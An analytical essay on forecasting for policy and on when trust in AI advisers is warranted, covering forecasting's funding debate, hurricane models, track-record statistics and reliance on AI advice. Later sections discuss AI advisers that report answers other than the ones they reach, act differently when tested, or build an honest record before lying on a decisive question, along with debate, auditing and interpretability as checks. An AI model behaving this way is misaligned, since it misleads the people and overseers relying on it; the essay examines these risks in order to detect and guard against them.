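The Swift Centre's director once led the British Treasury's team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine. In the director's experience, a bare percentage in a briefing rarely reaches the minister, because a senior official or the minister's staff will send it back as too technical. The director also found that some ministers couldn't read a graph properly. A forecast therefore needs to come with reasons that a busy person can follow and repeat to others.

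Some funders already pay for explanations as well as accurate forecasts. RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, ran a contest with Metaculus on 21 policy questions, such as the risk of coups in Africa. The most accurate forecaster won $927, while the person who best explained what could change the outcomes won $1,600.

Numbers can also help officials before anything goes to the minister. Two advisers may both call a ceasefire "likely" and leave the meeting thinking they agree. If they have to write down probabilities, and one writes 55% and the other 95%, they will probably discuss why. The director thinks that most of the benefit comes from discovering such gaps, and that forecasters neglect this benefit because they compete on accuracy.

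Buying help is also slow, and an AI system that answers in five minutes doesn't speed up procurement. The Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials both wanted forecasting workshops, but the director couldn't find a funder to pay for them or for the six months it would take to get through procurement.

Someone with authority also has to want the answer. Scoring forecasts can embarrass powerful people, and a good average record may not reassure a leader who has to make one very important decision. Governments have tried forecasting and stopped. Britain closed its internal forecasting market, a US intelligence agency ended its own, and Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it.

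### The $100 million argument

In April 2026 the funding platform Manifund announced the *Manifund Essay Prize*, which asked how forecasting could lead to better decisions. The entry that drew the most responses, by Marcus Abramovitch, recommended that donors stop funding forecasting. Abramovitch was himself a successful forecaster who had ranked first on the forecasting site Manifold for about a year and had won tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket.

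Abramovitch estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and put in thousands of person-years of work. He knew of hardly any case where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something donors care about. By contrast, he said, animal charities can point to hundreds of millions of hens that no longer live in cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation to about 200,000 lives saved. Funders sometimes defend forecasting as a long shot that could do enormous good, but he replied that funders who back long shots have to stop when they fail.

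He also found it revealing that most of the money had gone to platforms and software. If forecasts were useful, he argued, donors would mostly pay teams to answer important questions. He compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, which enthusiasts also adopted before looking for a use. He thought the funding continued because a hobby had come to feel like good work, since forecasting is fun and lets people be right when others are wrong.

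Abramovitch got his total by adding up grants in a funder's spreadsheets. He made at least one mistake, listing the Swift Centre among the groups that had received millions. The centre's head replied that it hadn't and that most of its income came from clients, and Abramovitch accepted the correction. The overall figure is still plausible, because Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025 alone, the year before it closed.

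### What the defenders replied

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute partly agreed, admitting that the field's impact had been "far from the dream" and that funders should compare it with other research. But the chief executive thought Abramovitch had chosen the wrong comparison, because forecasting research is more like a think tank or a public source of statistics such as Our World in Data, which helps many users a little each. The chief executive also argued that the field is young, as serious efforts to serve decision-makers began only a few years ago.

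The head of the Swift Centre also accepted that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things. In this view, a few hundred thousand dollars would be enough to maintain core platforms such as Metaculus. The centre's head argued that donors had never properly funded the work of helping institutions use forecasts, and had then concluded from the results that forecasts were useless.

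Both gave examples, most of them confidential:

| Reported use | Reported by | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| A tournament partly inspired Coefficient Giving's call for better AI benchmarks | Forecasting Research Institute | The funder's public write-up cites the tournament |
| Research informed major reports, including the International AI Safety Report | Forecasting Research Institute | The citations |
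| Forecasts informed AI companies' rules on safeguards for more capable models | Forecasting Research Institute | Little, because most details are confidential |
| Staff advised senior US national security officials | Forecasting Research Institute | Little, because most details are confidential |
| Staff are advising a British minister's team on a central policy | Swift Centre | Nothing yet, because the head didn't name the minister or the policy |

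Only the benchmark case publicly links a particular forecast to a particular decision. Forecasters in the tournament had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and that progress on them wouldn't settle the main disagreements about AI's effects. Those predictions are a good reason to fund different benchmarks. But Coefficient Giving also commissions research from the institute, so the forecasters influenced a funder that already trusted their work.

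The confidential cases may well be real, since an AI company has good reasons not to publish how it decides on safeguards against biological weapons. But readers can't tell whether a forecast changed the decision or only supported a choice managers had already made, nor whether any change was for the better. One reader suspected that helping AI companies was harmful overall. An independent evaluator could sign a confidentiality agreement, interview the officials and managers involved, and publish only a judgement on how much the forecasts affected their decisions.

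GiveWell, which recommends charities, has tried a more open approach. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* describes a contest in which five people shared $3,500 for their comments on forecasting questions. GiveWell already publishes its reasoning, so anyone can compare it with those comments and look for changes in later grants. Other funders could copy this at little cost.

### Was it worth the money?

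The two sides would need to know how much donors and governments spend on AI policy, what share of it forecasts redirect, and how much more good the redirected money does. With invented figures of $1 billion a year, 5% and 20%, the gain would be worth $10 million a year, less than the Forecasting Fund granted in 2025. If the spending were $5 billion, the gain would be $50 million, well above the grants. The institute's chief executive argues similarly that a very small share of the billions going into AI policy should pay for clearer thinking. But nobody has published an estimate of the share that forecasts redirect or of how much more good that money does.

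Abramovitch is right that forecasters should have to produce this evidence. His case against paying for more platforms and contests is strong, and his opponents concede much of it. But he goes too far in concluding that donors should stop funding forecasting altogether, because most of their money paid for producing forecasts and little for getting people to use them.

Founders Pledge recently took the second approach with a grant to set up a forecasting practice inside a think tank that works on international security. The superforecaster who investigated the grant found that almost everyone interviewed cared less about getting good forecasts than about the forecasting process, which makes people ask precise questions and say where they disagree. If they are right, funders should judge such projects by whether the think tank's advice improves, and treat a good Brier score as only part of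 the evidence.

Forecasts can influence decisions more easily in research, where a researcher can act on one without persuading a minister. Economists have begun to use predictions of an experiment's result to decide how many participants they need. According to one researcher who took part in the dispute, averaging several experts' predictions reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments removed about 60% of what was left, leaving about 16% of the original error.

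### How far forecasters underestimated AI

Longtermists most want good forecasts for AI policy, an area where superforecasters have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd took part in a forecasting panel and included his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most.

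| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
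| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

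Forecasters did better in a different survey, made for a single year, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

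Some people instead overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described an extremely fast takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. They helped write the scenario, so their assessment was not independent. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% and still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

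Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. When a model improves steadily, its score may double from 2% to 4% and later from 10% to 20%, which looks like a sudden jump to anyone who expected another two points.

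These misses aren't independent. A forecaster who wrongly expected the slower trend would have been too low on mathematics, programming and revenue, so the five rows in the table are closer to one or two mistakes than to five. The record is therefore less damning than it looks, but asking more superforecasters wouldn't have helped much, because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share.

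The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. The institute's chief executive, who had been "underwhelmed" by both groups' accuracy on AI capabilities, wants to use its long-running panel to identify the people who are best at forecasting AI.

Until there is such a list, a government or company would be unwise to plan around superforecasters' central estimate of when a dangerous ability will arrive. If that estimate is two years, those responsible for safeguards should ask what would happen if the ability arrived in six months. Preparing early may waste some money, but it reduces the risk of having a dangerous model without safeguards. It also makes sense to consult people with a good record of forecasting AI in particular, and to discount company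 leaders' forecasts only a little. Todd found that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to eighteen months.

Simply raising forecasts to correct for past underestimates would be risky. If progress slowed, the corrected forecasts would be too high, and officials who had prepared for something that didn't happen might take the next warning less seriously.

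### Why AI forecasts might catch on

Organisations were slow to use human forecasters, but that may not predict how they will treat AI. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought tentatively explains the slow uptake by suggesting that good forecasting habits help, but not enough for an outsider who has them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't. On this view, a skilled forecaster who knows nothing about banking won't put bankers out of work, so bankers feel little pressure to change, and professional cultures change slowly.

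AI developers already measure their systems with numbers, so scoring an AI system's probabilities requires much less cultural change. Finnveden also expected AI to become better than human experts in many other ways, so organisations would adopt it for those reasons and get its forecasting skill as well. A ministry might buy an AI system to summarise documents and find that it can also estimate how likely a bill is to pass.

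Finnveden expected more friction in governments than elsewhere and suggested improving the tools outside government first, but held this view weakly. Finnveden also wanted AI companies to use such tools early, because their decisions matter so much and because outside developers may fall behind once the companies keep their best models for themselves.

AI forecasts also cost much less than forecasts from human teams. Alexander asked one AI forecaster how likely a new project was to halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody would pay a human team tens of thousands of dollars to answer a question like this out of curiosity. Officials could also give an AI system confidential documents, and the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive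 has heard that this is especially important to decision-makers.

Alexander thinks people may find a forecast of "11%" more natural from a machine than from a person, and may be less likely to suspect political bias. But he doubts this will do much for policy, because governments already keep policies that hardly any expert supports, and it isn't obvious why they would listen to one more expert.

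His own reaction is an example. He asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his movement is spending heavily to bring about. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He decided that such systems probably aren't reliable on this kind of question, and he didn't give up hope. He may be right, given the systems' record on questions about AI, but a minister could dismiss any unwelcome forecast for the same reason.

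A 1% chance isn't necessarily a reason to stop, either. If the treaty would be valuable enough, raising its chances from 1% to 2% could justify the campaign. To decide, the campaigners would need a different forecast that estimates how much their work changes the treaty's chances.

### Who uses AI for this so far

Businesses are the easiest customers to identify. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, Manifund's review of the contest, quotes an entry on companies that sell AI predictions. Simile simulates how people and organisations behave, and has modelled nine thousand stores of the pharmacy chain CVS to help decide where to shelve products. Aaru builds artificial populations, and its customers include the consultancies Accenture and EY and some political campaigns. Mantic sells briefs with probabilities.

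Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 and Aaru raised $50 million two months earlier, while Mantic raised $4 million over roughly the same period. Investors apparently see a larger market for simulations that let customers try out a decision than for probabilities, which fits what the builders of AI forecasting tools had heard from their users. But funding and customer lists are evidence only of demand, and a simulated shopper can be convincing without behaving like a real one. CVS could test the simulation by rearranging the shelves in a random half of its stores and comparing sales with the predicted result.

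Some of the clearest public cases come from local governments. Fort Collins used AI to analyse residents' responses about a piece of land, and Warren County, Kentucky, used the results of its AI-assisted consultation in a strategic plan. In both places AI organised residents' views, and officials still had to decide what to do.

National governments have mostly shown interest. The Forecasting Research Institute says senior US national security officials took notice of its finding that AI could soon match top forecasters. It has also given presentations to Britain's science and technology department and to the Congressional Budget Office, the model for the AI advisory agency that Finnveden proposed, but presentations aren't evidence that policy changed. AI companies are closer to using forecasts in their own decisions, judging by accounts from the institute and the Swift Centre. Those accounts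 are about forecasting in general, however, and it is unclear from them how much of the work AI did.

None of these accounts compares decisions made with the tools to similar decisions made without them. One of the researchers who replied to Abramovitch is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making. A government could run a simple trial on routine choices, such as which bridges to inspect first. Officials would write down their preferred option and what would change their minds, and a random half would then receive an AI analysis before making the final decision. The government could count how often the analysis changed a choice, and later check whether inspectors found dangerous bridges more often when they followed that half's choices.

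## What would make trust in an AI adviser warranted

An inspector who follows an AI system's advice about which bridge to check first soon finds out whether that bridge needed checking. A cabinet that asks an AI system whether to go to war, or whether to sign a treaty pausing AI development, can't test the answer this way before it has to decide. The cabinet and everyone else whose agreement the decision requires need some other reason to believe the answer. Hurricane forecasting offers an example of a good reason, because forecasters already rely on AI when lives are at stake and can explain why.

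### How a hurricane model earned its place

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its forecasts in June 2025. By November 2026 its operations chief, Dan Brown, named Google DeepMind's model and the centre's own method of blending several models among the best-performing aids for predicting a storm's path and strength, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

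The centre could judge the newcomer quickly because it had been scoring forecasts for decades. Every six hours during a storm, it predicts the storm's position at eight times from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct the actual path and measure how far off each prediction was. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how they turn the distances into a measure of skill:

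Skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline comes from a simple program that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. If the baseline misses by 200 miles on average and a forecaster misses by 60, the forecaster's skill is 70%. Comparing forecasters with the baseline stops a season of easy storms from inflating their scores. In 2025 the centre's own Atlantic forecasts missed by an average of 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days.

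The centre's staff compare models only on forecasts made at the same times for the same storms. DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecasts up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and beat them from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The result is easier to believe because the centre was reporting that someone else's model had outdone its own experts.

The model did even better the next year. Up to 6 September 2026, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane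 forecasts*, 2026). One storm is weak evidence, though, and in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett declines to judge any model by a single success or failure.

People still write the official hurricane forecast. A model's prediction can swing widely from one six-hourly run to the next, and a city can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations in response. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and changed more steadily.

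A one-off political decision lacks most of what made this possible. The table compares hurricane tracks with a treaty between two rival countries to stop training more powerful AI models for a year.

| Condition | Hurricane track | Treaty to pause AI training |
|---|---|---|
| When the answer arrives | Within five days | Perhaps years later, and never for the option the countries reject |
| Similar cases | 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 | Hardly any |
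| Baseline for comparison | A simple program that everyone accepts | None that both countries accept |
| Effect of the advice on the outcome | None on the storm's path | Large, since each country may act on it |
| People with a reason to corrupt the advice | Hardly anyone | Both governments and perhaps the developer |
| Chance to correct a mistake | A new forecast six hours later | Possibly none |

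### Trust and trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) calls a person's trust in an adviser warranted when the adviser's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a ministry trusts an AI adviser because its reports look professional. If someone secretly swapped in a worse model and kept the layout, the ministry would trust it just as much. Its trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the original model was excellent. The paper suggests testing for this by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If their trust doesn't change, it depends on something other than the system's trustworthiness.

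Trust in an adviser also has to be specific to the kind of question. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but it underestimated storm strength so badly that historical averages would have been more accurate. A forecaster could reasonably have trusted its tracks while ignoring its wind speeds. Similarly, an AI adviser that is good at estimating how many chips a rival country owns might still be bad at judging what that country's leaders intend.

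Advisers built on language models also raise a question of honesty that hardly comes up with a weather model. A language model may work out one answer and give another, perhaps because its training rewarded pleasing the user or because someone tampered with it. Thousands of accurate forecasts show that it can find the answer and that it reports it when there is nothing to gain by lying, but not that it would report an answer that hurt its developer. Greater capability makes this problem worse, because the adviser can defend a false conclusion with better arguments.

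Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a common view that people can trust only those who can take responsibility for what they do. Scientists may rely on an instrument if somebody understands it and takes responsibility for it, but large AI models don't meet this condition because nobody fully understands how they reach their results. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes treating an AI system as if it were a human witness wherever the comparison is useful, without assuming that it has intentions. Researchers could then draw on a long debate about when to believe human experts.

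### What a layperson can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between experts who disagree: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert, whether either has a bias or something to gain, and how often each has been right before. Goldman thought the last might be the most useful. Laypeople can check old predictions, then use the results to judge new ones. For example, hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one.

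Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that laypeople can't apply such criteria well enough to settle a real dispute. A well-prepared lobbyist may out-argue a climate scientist. Agreement among experts means little unless they reached their views with some independence. Scientists rely on each other in so many ways that only insiders can tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Levy concludes that people mostly use the criteria to extend their trust from existing sources to new ones, so those who start with bad sources are likely to end up trusting more of them.

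Goldman's answer works well for hurricane forecasts, since everyone can see where the storm went. Levy's objection is stronger when there is no visible outcome. A government and its opposition may trust different people, so they may reach different verdicts on the same AI adviser.

This makes a collective decision more demanding than a private one. An investor needs only enough evidence to satisfy herself. If two countries are to pause AI training on an adviser's recommendation, each needs reasons to trust the adviser that it can accept given its own assumptions. Each also needs to know that the other has accepted the advice, because pausing alone could be worse than not pausing. If one government tests the adviser in secret, the other has no reason to believe the result, however thorough the tests were.

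### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose an adviser has answered n independent questions without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

An adviser that makes no mistakes in 30 trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 10%, and one that makes none in 300 could still have a rate as high as about 1%. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, or about 4,700 with one. Even 0.1% may be too high. If governments consult an adviser with that failure rate on 50 decisions, each of which could end in disaster, there is about a 5% chance that it fails at least once.

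Safety engineers have long known about this problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

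Fixing a fault can introduce a new one, so the only way to be confident in a repaired program is to run it for a long time again. AI companies replace their models so often that an adviser may never build up a long record, since much of its history belongs to earlier versions.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent. The hurricane centre's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered only 13 storms. If a model had made all 240 without a serious error, and the forecasts were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 1.2%. But forecasts of the same storm at noon and at six o'clock are made in nearly the same weather. If each storm counts as a single trial, the limit rises to about 21%, and the right figure is somewhere in between.

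The same problem is worse for rare political crises, since even 3,000 questions about past wars would cover far fewer conflicts, many with shared causes. Using the same model every time also links the trials, because a model that misunderstands how leaders behave when they fear a nuclear attack may make that mistake in every such crisis.

Tests of an adviser also differ from the real decisions that matter. Jacovi and Miller point out that an evaluation supports trust only if its cases resemble those in which people will rely on the system. In a real crisis, an enemy has much more reason to feed the adviser false information than in an exercise, and an adviser with a hidden aim has more to gain from lying. The evidence is weaker still if a model recognises when it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use.

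### From questions with answers to questions without them

If nobody can score an adviser on the question at hand, its record on other questions might still be some reason to trust it. An astronomer who has correctly predicted ten eclipses deserves to be believed about the eleventh because the same theory produces all the predictions, but that record is no reason to take the astronomer's advice about a treaty.

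A model can be good at one part of a subject and poor at another. Forecasters found the European weather model's weakness on storm strength because they could measure the wind. In August 2026 the developers introduced a correction that would have cut the 2025 errors to about a third of their size. Without the wind measurements, people might have trusted the model's wind speeds because its maps were good.

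Researchers can test whether an adviser's skill transfers to new subjects by holding back a whole subject during development. They could develop an adviser using questions on economics, elections and medicine, score it on military history, then start again with a different subject held back. An adviser that did well on every held-back subject would deserve more trust on the next unfamiliar one. But all these subjects have answers to check against, and subjects without them may differ in ways that make the adviser less reliable.

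Forethought distinguishes two effects of missing ground truth. At first, it just holds developers back. Later, their methods may become good enough to build a powerful tool but still point it in slightly the wrong direction. The tool then steers its users' beliefs away from the truth in ways nobody detects, which Forethought calls epistemic misalignment. This can happen even if no one intends it and the AI doesn't seek power.

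Suppose people's approval of an AI adviser's answer is the sum of the answer's accuracy and its charm, the two are unrelated, and charm has twice the standard deviation of accuracy. Charm then accounts for four-fifths of the variance in approval, so if developers keep selecting the answers people like best, on average four-fifths of the gain in approval comes from charm and one-fifth from accuracy. If charming answers also tend strongly to be less accurate (a correlation below −0.5), the adviser becomes less accurate while its ratings go up.

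Forethought's example is the moral status of digital minds, where no later event would clearly reveal a mistake. Bad advice might persuade people to hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious or to mistreat conscious ones.

### Advisers told to mislead

Finnveden's proposed experiments with deceptive advisers address honesty more directly. Participants would answer questions whose answers the researchers know but the participants can't look up. Some would work alone, some with an honest adviser, and some with one that tries to mislead them.

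Suppose, with invented figures, that people answer 60% of the questions correctly alone, 80% with the honest adviser and 45% with the misleading one. Someone who doesn't know which adviser they have would still do better on average by listening if the chance that it is misleading is below 57%. But this calculation gives every question equal weight. A deceptive adviser could build up an excellent record by being honest about 99 small matters, then lie about the one that decides a war.

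The experiment is more useful for comparing safeguards. Researchers could give half of the participants a second AI system that criticises the adviser, or require the adviser to cite a source for every claim, then measure how much of the lost accuracy people recover. Governments shouldn't rely on a safeguard that fails this test, but passing shows only that it works against the deceptions this model used, and a stronger model may find others.

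These experiments are also a poor guide to epistemic misalignment. The researchers have to know the right answer before they can ask a model to hide it, so they can't plant a mistake they believe themselves. An adviser trained on human approval is especially likely to repeat such mistakes.

### Debate and the problem of AI checking AI

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on work they can't fully check. In one method, called debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a less informed judge, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

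For example, one copy might claim that satellites would reveal any secret data centre within a month. Analysts could take weeks to check everything behind that claim. The other copy can point out its biggest weakness, such as a known data centre that satellites missed for a year, and the judge has to check only that.

Goldman described a similar way to judge human experts. If one expert can answer every objection and the other can't, a layperson has some reason to believe the first, even without following the details. Goldman warned that speed and polish are unreliable signs, and Levy expects skilled debaters to beat real experts who debate badly. Using two copies of the same model reduces that problem because they are about equally skilled, but they also share blind spots, so neither is likely to point out a mistake that both make. If the judge can't check even one step, the more persuasive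 side may win even if it is wrong.

Debate therefore depends on it being easier to persuade people of true claims than of false ones. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought mentions a test in which the models of the time seemed much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. That was encouraging, but the gap may not last, so someone has to repeat the test as models improve.

People can also split a long argument into small steps and check a random sample. This catches careless work better than a deliberate lie. If 20 of an argument's 200 steps are wrong, a check of 20 steps will find at least one about 89% of the time. If a single step is wrong and the whole conclusion depends on it, the same check will miss it 90% of the time.

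In another approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measure whether it becomes more accurate than the weaker one. If it does, people may be able to train advisers that know more than they do. Researchers can measure this only on questions with known answers, so they again have to assume that the result holds for questions without them.

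Using AI to check AI advice would allow more of it to be checked, but the checking systems would need checking too. Suppose 4% of a system's judgements contain a subtle error, and developers use it to train the next system, which they use to train another, and so on. If each generation removes half of the errors it inherits and adds new ones to 1% of its judgements, the error rate falls towards 2%. If each generation keeps all the old errors and adds another percentage point, the rate reaches 14% after ten generations. Developers who relied only on the systems' own judgements might not be able to distinguish the two cases, because each system approves of its successor. They need some answers from outside the chain, and Forethought admits that it has no clear picture of how to get such answers where ground truth is missing.

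### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model produces its answers. If they succeeded, they might be able to show that an adviser had reached one conclusion and reported another. This would be direct evidence about honesty, which a record of good answers can't provide.

Jacovi and Miller say this kind of trust requires the user both to understand the model's real reasoning and to recognise it as good. A patient may be able to follow every branch of a simple diagnostic decision tree without knowing whether the branches make medical sense. A minister reading an explanation of a military forecast is often in the same position.

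It is easier to rule out a particular bad reason for an AI adviser's estimate than to confirm that the estimate is right. Even someone with no military expertise knows that an estimate of whether a country will cheat on an agreement shouldn't depend on how many commas are in the briefing or which government paid for the adviser. If researchers could show that neither affected the answer, both sides would have a little more reason to believe it.

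*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interacting with a model and observing its behaviour is both necessary and sufficient. Hurricane forecasting partly supports this, since forecasters already use AI models while researchers are still working on ways to explain the models' output. But forecasters can observe hundreds of relevant cases a year. A one-off decision offers much less behavioural evidence, so examining the model's internals would be far more useful. Even then, researchers have to test a lie detector based on those internals on lies they already know about, and it might miss a new kind of lie.

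### Auditors for every side

Most politicians and voters will never examine a model, so they have to rely on someone who has. Forethought wants tools to record how they reach their answers. Auditors could inspect these records when people disagree about whether a tool deserves trust.

Finnveden's essay lists several findings that independent evaluators could publish about a model. They could report what share of its statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether it tells different audiences contradictory things. They could check whether it becomes evasive or changes its sources when a question touches on politics or its developer's business. They could also test whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing it with the model. If people consistently do worse, the model may be misleading them even if everything it says is true.

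It matters who pays the auditor. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An auditor that depends on AI companies for its income faces the same temptation to favour its funders.

The auditors need testing too. Someone could plant faults in ten models and see whether an auditor finds them. With so few trials, an auditor that found all ten could still be missing up to about 26% of such faults. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

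Levy's argument is a good reason to have several auditors. If people mainly extend trust from sources they already trust, no single auditor will convince everyone, however neutral it is. Finnveden wants as many groups as possible to have a technically skilled institution they trust to check an AI system. A government, its opposition and a foreign rival could each choose their own auditor to examine the same model. A digital fingerprint of the model's files would show that nobody had swapped in another version. The opposition then wouldn't have to understand the model or believe the government's experts.

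Checking an AI adviser for hidden instructions is much harder between rival countries than inside one. An auditor with enough access to find a hidden instruction may also be able to steal the model or learn what its owner has asked it. The sealed computers that people have proposed for arms inspections might help, but both sides would have to trust those as well.

### When rivals' systems agree

Shulman's suggestion that rival countries each train their own adviser avoids some of these problems, because neither has to show the other its model. A country may suspect bias if its rival's adviser says that a treaty is fair to both, but bias toward one side can't easily explain why both countries' advisers would say so.

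Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence if the systems tend to make the same mistakes. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence when that expert would have been just as likely to agree if the claim were false. For example, if a guru's thousand followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his own word.

Suppose three AI systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. All three give the same answer to a question for which yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand.

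| How the systems' mistakes are related | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Each system makes its mistakes independently | 99.9% |
| Half of each system's mistakes are ones that all three make together | 94% |
| All three systems always make the same mistakes | 90% |

Even a moderate overlap removes most of the benefit. AI systems from rival countries may overlap a lot, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same training text. Some developers also train their models on the output of other companies' models. An error that most human writers share could end up in all of these systems. By contrast, Hogsett values AI weather models partly because they work differently from physics-based ones and so make different types of errors. But the AI models learned from data that physics-based models had helped to produce, so the two kinds aren't fully independent.

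Two countries could measure how much their AI advisers' mistakes overlap by giving both advisers the same 1,000 questions with known answers. If each is wrong on 100, independent mistakes would coincide on about ten questions. If they coincide on 60, agreement between the advisers is much weaker evidence than it seems. The countries could do this without revealing how either system works, but the test would show the overlap only on questions that people can check.

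Disagreement can be useful too. If one adviser predicts cheating and the other doesn't, the countries can ask each system which facts its answer depends on. They may find that the answers differ because the systems assume different amounts of electricity use for a hidden data centre, which engineers on both sides can measure.

Combining a track record, audits and a comparison with a rival's system should work better than any one of them alone. Suppose a serious flaw has a 20% chance of getting past each check. If those chances are independent, only 0.8% of flaws get past all three. But some flaws could escape every check because they appear only in a real crisis, and if most of the flaws that escape one check are of this kind, close to 20% get past all three. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to prove the extreme reliability they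 considered.

The two countries could instead make the decision depend less on the adviser. They might pause for one month with inspections, have both advisers predict what the inspectors will find, and extend the pause only if the predictions are accurate. A mistake would do less harm, and each month would add to a track record that both sides can see. A missile launch can't be divided into monthly steps, so a country would need much stronger evidence before trusting an adviser that recommended one.

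## How people respond to AI advice

A trustworthy AI adviser does little good unless people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Experiments have found many cases of both. Simply making people trust AI more will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so people need help telling good advice from bad.

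### Good advice and bad advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that had assessed each car's photographs and its technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw the system's assessment of each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be right, but people who could see it followed the advice more often, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions.

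Professionals also reject good AI advice and accept bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model's help raised 46 doctors' accuracy on medical cases from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors switched answers 64% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, but they also gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the model was wrong.

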